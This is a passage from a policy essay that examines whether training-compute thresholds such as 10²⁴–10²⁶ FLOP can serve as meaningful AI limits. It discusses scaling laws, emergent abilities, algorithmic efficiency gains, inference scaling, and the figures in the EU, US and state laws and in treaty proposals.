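| 10²⁴ FLOP | 96 billion parameters | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 312 billion parameters | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.0 trillion parameters | 16.4 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 |

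Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by 34%, at every point on the curve. The faulty original constants give 30% instead, but the reduction is still the same at every point. A developer who exceeds a limit by 10% lowers the reducible loss by 1.7%, whether the limit is 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

A chain reaction changes abruptly at k = 1, where each fission causes on average one more. The expression for the reducible loss has no such change at any positive value of C. Its graph on logarithmic axes is a straight line, so without the axis labels a reader could not tell 10²⁴ from 10²⁶.

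The full formula does contain a special point, where the reducible loss equals E, but it is too low to be a useful threshold. It occurs at about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in half an hour.

The differences in total loss also look small. A loss of 1.960 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14.1%. A hundred times more compute raises that to 15.3%, and an ideal predictor would reach 16.2%. Most of what makes one model more useful or more dangerous than another lies somewhere in those small differences, but the formula does not show where.

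### How far to trust the curve

The curve is smooth partly by assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the form of the equation before fitting it, and an equation of that form cannot have a kink. The evidence for smoothness is that measured losses lie close to such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude, as *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports.

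Extrapolation is a bigger problem. One of the main sets of Chinchilla runs stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the table above goes far beyond it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for every version of the formula that fitted them at least as well as the one the standard method returns. They then extended these versions to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this came from imprecise optimisation, but in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold. Negotiators who fitted a curve to small runs might therefore be unable to convert a treaty's maximum loss into FLOP to within a factor of ten.

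Training compute does not even determine the loss of a particular model, because developers often depart from the best split between parameters and training tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter and lists models far above that ratio, whose developers wanted something small and cheap to run. With 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, a developer can train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives this model a reducible loss of 0.108, which a run with the best split would reach with less than half the compute.

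### From loss to harm

A treaty would be about harm, so someone has to connect a model's loss to harm. This requires working out what test scores a given loss corresponds to, what a model with those scores can do outside a test, and how much damage that ability could cause.

The link between loss and test scores has the best evidence. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and gave them 12 English and Chinese tests. Models with the same loss got the same scores, regardless of size or training time. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which this held across architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same.

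Predictions get worse outside such controlled conditions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that scores followed a simple linear trend in the loss in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a more optimistic result, a law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from FLOP. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) helps reconcile the two results. It reports that such laws often work in controlled settings but often fail in realistic ones, where developers use different methods, and that training after the main run can shift scores substantially with no change in pre-training compute. An international limit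 would have to cover rival developers with different data and methods, where the predictions are weakest.

Some researchers have tried to predict the performance of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) found that training compute correlates strongly with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. But the best of the six forecasting methods it compared started from a model's release date. This may be because the date reflects everything that improves over time, including methods as well as compute. The paper forecast that agents would fix 55% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, or 85% if developers put more effort into getting the best performance from the model. The same models' scores could therefore differ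 by 30 percentage points because of work that adds almost nothing to training compute.

Less is known about how scores translate into real-world ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants a strict international limit on training compute, but its staff acknowledge this difficulty in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. They write that the loss "is itself meaningless" until someone ties it to real abilities, and that matching benchmarks to real use is notoriously hard.

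A threshold could be based on how hard it is to distinguish a model's text from a human's, instead of on benchmarks. By a rough calculation from the loss formula, a perfect judge reading human text gains evidence that the model did not write it at an average rate per token equal to the model's loss minus the irreducible loss (L − E). The judge needs about three units of evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1, which takes 21 tokens for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 32 at 10²⁵ and 48 at 10²⁶. The length grows by about half with each tenfold increase in compute, so someone would still have to decide what length is dangerous.

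Harm also depends on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number of people who want to misuse AI, their skill, and how well institutions can cope with attacks and accidents. Such factors don't affect whether a mass of plutonium is critical, but they do change how much harm a model can do. For example, a model that finds flaws in software does less damage once companies have used a similar model to fix them, even though its training compute is the same.

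### Abilities that appear suddenly

Models' abilities could still change suddenly even if loss changes smoothly. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the cases they collected, performance stayed close to random guessing "until a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rose well above chance. They also call this a phase transition, the term physicists use for freezing and boiling. If dangerous abilities emerged in this way, a limit could be set just below the transition.

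The abilities that Wei and colleagues list don't all appear at the same amount of training compute. Writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Models needed 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 28,000 times as much, to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The amount also differs between model families. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and Google's LaMDA models at about 10²³. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data might lower it.

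Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it has probability p of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, its probability of getting credit is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
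|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score in the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team also deliberately produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

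This is a strong reply to the claim that models change abruptly inside, but it is less reassuring about danger. Some harmful tasks are all-or-nothing. A five-step cyberattack may fail if one step goes wrong, so the last column could be the one that matters. Even then, where the rise occurs depends on how many steps the attack has and how much a human helps, so different attacks would have different thresholds.

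The choice of scoring rule does not explain every sudden jump in performance. Wei and colleagues pointed out that jumps also occur in tasks where the model only picks a category. Du and colleagues found that on four of their 12 tests, covering exams and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The pattern held on the two exam sets when they used continuous scores. This is the closest result in this literature to a common tipping point, but scores rose gradually after that point rather than jumping. The figure also comes from one mixture of data and one way of dividing text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in another developer's model could correspond to a different level of ability.

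More recent experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, some models learned a method that carried over to the longer numbers while others failed almost entirely, and this split remained under a continuous score. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump, or none, by chance.

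Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No model below a minimum size learned the method at all, but at that size some models did. This resembles a critical mass more closely than anything else in the dispute. However, the minimum was three layers in one series of models and two attention heads per layer in another (attention heads are the components that select which earlier tokens to use). It was a minimum for the model's structure on one task, not a number of FLOP, and it was well below the size at which most models succeeded. To find such a minimum for a dangerous ability this way, researchers would have to train many models, some of which would have the ability.

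Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar randomness within single training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined small language models of five sizes, with ten runs of each. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly but at unpredictable moments, and some of the smaller models never acquired them. Larger models acquired them earlier on average. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to, and when the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, much of the ability appeared there too. The change is therefore real and has an identifiable mechanism, but two runs with the same compute can end up on different sides of it. This means a limit in FLOP could at best correspond to a chosen probability that the ability appears.

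All this evidence comes from small models and mostly harmless tasks, and dangerous abilities in the largest models may behave differently. Sudden changes would still be a problem for regulators because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, they make it unsafe to infer what a large model will do from tests on smaller ones, or on the same model earlier in training. If abilities grow smoothly, there is no natural place for a limit. If they appear suddenly and unpredictably, there may be natural places, but governments would learn where one was only after somebody had crossed it.

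### AI that automates AI research

Another possible natural threshold is the point at which AI systems can do the research that improves AI systems. The better systems would then find further improvements, so progress could become self-sustaining.

AI progress that speeds up further AI research has the same mathematical form as a chain reaction. Suppose each unit of progress enables AI researchers to make r further units. If r is below one, progress dies out. If r is above one, progress accelerates until something else runs short, such as chips or electricity. The change at r = 1 would be a real discontinuity in this mathematical model, and it matters more to governments than whether an AI system can add 40-digit numbers.

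The critical value, however, is r = 1, not an amount of training compute. More training compute presumably makes a model a better researcher, which affects r. But r also depends on how many copies of the model a developer can run, how much compute is left for experiments, how much work still has to wait for humans, and how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. A company with many chips might pass r = 1 using a model that would leave a company with fewer chips below it. The k of a lump of plutonium also depends on several conditions, but physicists can measure the relevant properties and calculate k before anyone assembles the lump. Estimating r would require knowing how productive a future AI researcher will be and how hard its problems will be.

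According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an automated AI researcher, or a system far more capable than humans. Its staff thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research on its own within a couple of years, and note that OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Converting these dates into FLOP would require knowing what methods and data developers will be using by then.

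Widespread access to an automated researcher would also make an agreement harder to enforce, because inspectors would find it harder to verify a ban on research into better training methods. Yet scaling laws assume that methods and data stay fixed, so they would become more useful if such a ban succeeded. The institute's staff think that solid predictions might then be possible, so the best evidence for where to set a limit could arrive only after states had agreed on one.

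## How the compute needed for a given capability falls

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates from this example that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. A limit fixed in FLOP would therefore permit increasingly capable models.

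If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, its efficiency gain is twofold. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by all the gains since some starting date, which is how much it would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Better training data counts as a gain too, so calling these gains "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading.

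### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered published test results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 230 of them with enough detail to use. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let both the parameters N and the training tokens D count for more the later a model appeared:

effective N = N × e^(m(Y − Y₀))

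effective D = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and m and d come from the fit. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(m + d) a year. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round the 2.7 to 3. Epoch AI gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64, recalculated from updated data. The estimate covers only pre-training and extends only to 2023.

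Loss on old text collections says little about recent models, and most benchmarks are useful only briefly, until the leading models all score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k they used families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer relying on compute alone would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much, to get the same improvement.

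This result is very sensitive to k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The confidence intervals for the three families together range from 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the compute needed falls for other developers to match a capability that someone has already reached. For each level of capability, the author found the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fitted a line through these models. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. The results for individual levels are erratic. One line shows a 30,000-fold fall per year, but it covers only seven months of 2025. The author's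 overall estimate for catch-up is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Catching up is probably easier than leading, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The small model's training total excludes the compute used to train the larger one.

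### Why the estimates disagree

These estimates all come from observing models that companies and universities built. Developers often keep their training compute secret. Compute also grew while methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate. The 2024 estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

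The choice of test also affects how important better methods appear, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes for image recognition. An old model can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, so better methods appear to explain nearly all the progress.

Epoch AI's survey found estimates whose combined ranges run from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold fall in the compute needed each year. Its author guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but he finds the implications odd. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though their designs are not very different.

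Part of the explanation may be that some methods help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. At the lowest compute they examined, all the improvements they tested together made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. With more compute, they made it 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimated that efficiency had grown by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data accounted for 88% of that gain.

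Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10²² FLOP and 100 times as efficient at 10²⁴. A developer who adopts it at the smaller budget and then moves to the larger one seems to have made another tenfold algorithmic gain without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if much of the measured progress comes from using more compute in this way, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. However, their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude, and their estimate of the total gain depends heavily on the slope they measured for LSTMs.

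Better data may account for much of the rest, as Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with different combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, newer recipes by a factor of 3.7, and both together by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year.

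This estimate is the lowest so far and the best controlled, though it also comes from small runs. Patel and Han note that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, while some changes to model design help only in large runs. They did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Most of their datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can improve that selection only up to a point.

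### What drift does to a fixed limit

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after n years a run of C FLOP does what a run of

C × gⁿ

would have done at the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 3 a year, a run at that limit five years after signing matches one of 10²⁴ × 3⁵, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on signing day. The other estimates give very different results:

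| Yearly factor | Source of the rate | What 10²⁴ FLOP matches after five years | Time until 10²⁴ does what 10²⁶ did at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10.2 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.2 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 20 | MIRI, for catch-up | 3.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.5 years |

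Errors in the rate compound each year, so if negotiators assume half the true rate, their five-year figure will be too low by a factor of 32. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects its agreement to take one to two years to come into force. Before it does, the effective compute allowed by the limit would grow by a factor of 3 to 9 at the historical rate, or 20 to 400 at the catch-up rate.

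The bottom row of the table is not a realistic forecast for a world with a limit. Distillation needs a teacher model, and Epoch AI points out that distillation alone cannot take a model beyond the capabilities of the best one already trained. A ban on larger runs would stop better teachers from appearing. But the institute's proposal would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so small models might catch up quickly with the best of the old ones and then improve much more slowly. Progress would then depend on how fast researchers find better methods and data at a fixed amount of compute. The two lowest rates in the table may be a better guide to this than the others, though neither measures it at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal's restrictions on research are meant to slow this progress further.

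### Compute spent after pre-training

The drift calculation leaves out capability gained from compute used after training. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, usually does better the longer it works through a problem before answering. This work uses compute at inference (each time someone uses the model), which doesn't count towards the training total.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute. Earlier work had found that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in powers of ten:

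effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, since the equivalent training exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

This takes little compute for a single question. A model trained as efficiently as possible with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 96 billion parameters, and each token it writes takes about two operations per parameter. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, an answer 10,000 times as long takes 10 million tokens, or 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in 80 minutes. But a million such answers would take nearly twice the compute used to train the model. Someone with few chips could therefore get a few very good answers, but could not run the model this way for millions of people.

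Ord regards the main limitation as the point at which many techniques stop improving performance with more inference, which takes further research to get past. He thought this research was moving quickly, and cited OpenAI's o3, which had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. The benefit of more inference is largest for tasks whose solutions can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, or that would take a person a long time.

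People disagree about how much the cost of inference matters. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that it matters little for catastrophic misuse, citing an experiment in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. A commenter replied that models are still far from being catastrophically dangerous on tasks that cheap, and that inference costs enough to matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

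Developments since Ord wrote support his general claim better than his most extreme example. He wrote after reports that larger pre-training runs were producing disappointing gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm those reports, although the news site Transformer argued in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the race to scale up pre-training was not over. Capabilities still kept rising. In the data of Ho and colleagues (2025), every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Patel and Han wrote in September 2026 that much of the previous two years' progress had come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces whatever works. But Epoch AI's survey lists an estimate that early reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about 10 times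 more pre-training compute, far less than the 1,000 times in Ord's example.

Reinforcement learning is easier to regulate than inference because it happens before release, so a rule can include its compute. The institute's proposal has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the main run. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total compute could differ widely in capability. Companies publish too little for outsiders to work out how the two kinds of training compare.

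Developers can also use inference to improve training. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching thousands of continuations before each move. Its developers trained the model to predict the results of that search, so that it played better without searching. They then ran the search again with the improved model and repeated the process. By the end, the model had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks a similar loop might work for language models but might also stall early, since most subjects have no equivalent of winning a game. If it works, a limit that left out the compute used to generate training data would miss most of the compute used to develop the model.

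Ord considers counting inference compute toward the threshold, but then the same model would be legal or illegal depending on how someone used it. He also suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use long reasoning, which would still regulate models rather than how they are used but would make the rule more complicated.

### Whether the fall has a floor

Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium. A simple early weapon used 5 or 6 kg. Even if 1 kg were enough, that would be at most a sixfold reduction in half a century. At a factor of 3 a year, AI developers achieve the same reduction in compute in about 20 months.

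Physics also limits how much bomb designs can improve. Compressing plutonium lowers its critical mass, but the denser the metal becomes, the harder it is to compress further. In any design, the chain reaction must sustain itself, and a kilogram of plutonium can release only a limited amount of energy. Inspectors can therefore set their target low enough that a new design won't make it obsolete.

Some problems in computing have a provable minimum too. Any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. A standard textbook method never needs more than 8,977, so no other comparison method can halve that number. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, found that improvements to well-known families of algorithms had slowed since the 1970s, and suggested that one reason may be that some were already optimal.

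No minimum like the one for sorting is known for training a dangerous AI model. Proving one would require defining the capability as exactly as sorting is defined, and "able to help build a biological weapon" has no such definition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that some gains have ceilings, since a chip cannot exceed 100% utilisation and a number cannot take up less than one bit. But these ceilings apply to the speed and cost of each operation, whereas a treaty limit in FLOP counts the number of operations.

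Negotiators need a lower bound, an amount of compute too small to produce a dangerous model by any method. The existing theoretical estimates give upper bounds instead. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates how much compute it would take to make a model's output indistinguishable from a human's, which is an upper bound because another method might need less. The closest thing to a lower bound is an observation by Ho and colleagues (2024), who found no compelling evidence that current or future methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

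## How the compute figures in laws and treaty proposals were chosen

Lawmakers and treaty drafters had to choose compute figures without a theoretical lower bound. Existing laws use 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and none of them forbids training above its figure. The treaty proposals do forbid it, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### The figures in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first legal compute figure in October 2023. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 and California's SB 53 in 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has two figures because it distinguishes general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, from the most advanced of them, which it classes as posing "systemic risk".

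| Rule | Figure | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | in force |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | document the model, adopt a copyright policy | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | notify the government, report on security, share the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
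| Same order, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10²³ | the same | the same |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | publish safety information, report critical incidents | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | publish a safety plan, report incidents | effective 1 January 2027 |

Heim and Koessler also mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

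### The EU's 10²⁵

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition compares models with one another and does not refer to any amount of harm. Heim and Koessler read the definition as covering a group of models that changes over time, because legislators who meant the leading models of a particular date would have named the date.

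Legislators probably chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study finds no immediately clear answer to where the figure should be.

At first, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold captured the leading models and little else. According to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU had officially crossed it by July 2024, and outsiders estimated that a few others had too, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. But the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above the threshold.

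They recommended raising the figure to 10²⁶. They argued that at 10²⁵ the rule would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their main concern was staff, since thorough evaluations require experts and the regulator has a limited number of them. The IAEA gave a similar reason for keeping its figure of 8 kg for plutonium when it listed the cost of safeguards among the factors it considered.

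The Commission has considered a change for over a year without making one. In July 2025 the news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on a plan to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies. In February 2026 the review was on an internal list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

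The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. The threshold is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the text as of 27 July, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

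*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold may contest the classification by trying to show, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. This is hard to do early on. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts, and Erben and colleagues point out that there is no model to test at that stage. The developer could at most point to similar existing models.

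### The EU's 10²³

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, provided the model generates language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been.

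This figure is based on model size. A recital of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, and the guidelines describe 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train such a model. Under the formula C = 6ND, a model with a billion parameters would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to use that much compute, more than 800 times as many as the usual 20 per parameter. A model with the best split between parameters and data would reach 10²³ FLOP at about 30 billion parameters. The conversion therefore favors developers, since most models with a billion parameters fall well below the threshold.

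Under the guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model met the test, so a developer can't escape the rules by shrinking the model afterwards.

### The American 10²⁶

Executive Order 14110 gave no reason for setting its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, with the 10²⁶ figure applying until the department did so. Heim and Koessler describe it as a threshold for future models, since no developer had officially reported a training run that large by July 2024. Through the reports, the government would have learned about models whose abilities were hard to predict because nobody had built anything like them.

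The leading models in 2024 used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU set its threshold low enough to cover them, while the United States set its threshold just above them, at ten times the European figure. This difference doesn't show that the two governments disagreed about what is dangerous.

The order's lower figure, 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, had a weaker basis. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a lower figure makes some sense. But Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suit biological tools. Few researchers have studied scaling laws for these tools, and the quality of the data matters much more to what they can do. A regulator might also struggle to oversee every laboratory that could afford a training run of this size, because there are so many.

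In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps that threshold but mostly requires disclosure. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

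California and New York also set thresholds in dollars. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only if the compute had cost more than $100 million. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the final version of New York's bill follows SB 53. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming cheap rented chips, so the compute and cost thresholds were roughly equivalent at the time. They will diverge because the amount of compute a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

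When the two states wrote 10²⁶ into law, the order that had introduced the figure was no longer in force. The figure had become the American standard, much as the 20% enrichment line remained in use after the export policy it was written for had ended.

### The treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them cover verification methods and leave the threshold open. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Some of these limit computing speed as well as total compute. A speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100 H100 chips, and 10²⁰ FLOP/s to about 100,000.

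| Proposal | Forbidden training compute | Forbidden speed | Needs a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | – | above 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10²⁷ FLOP | above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | above 10²⁷ FLOP | above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

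The two proposals with the same ban on total compute set different speed limits. A single cluster running at Aguirre's limit could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. At the limit that Miotti and colleagues propose, it would need more than three years, so the speed limit would constrain most developers more than the ban on total compute would.

The highest compute threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium was eight times the one its critics wanted. The difference in compute is also large by the industry's standards, equal to between four and five years of growth in the largest training runs. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP has 71% less reducible loss than one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

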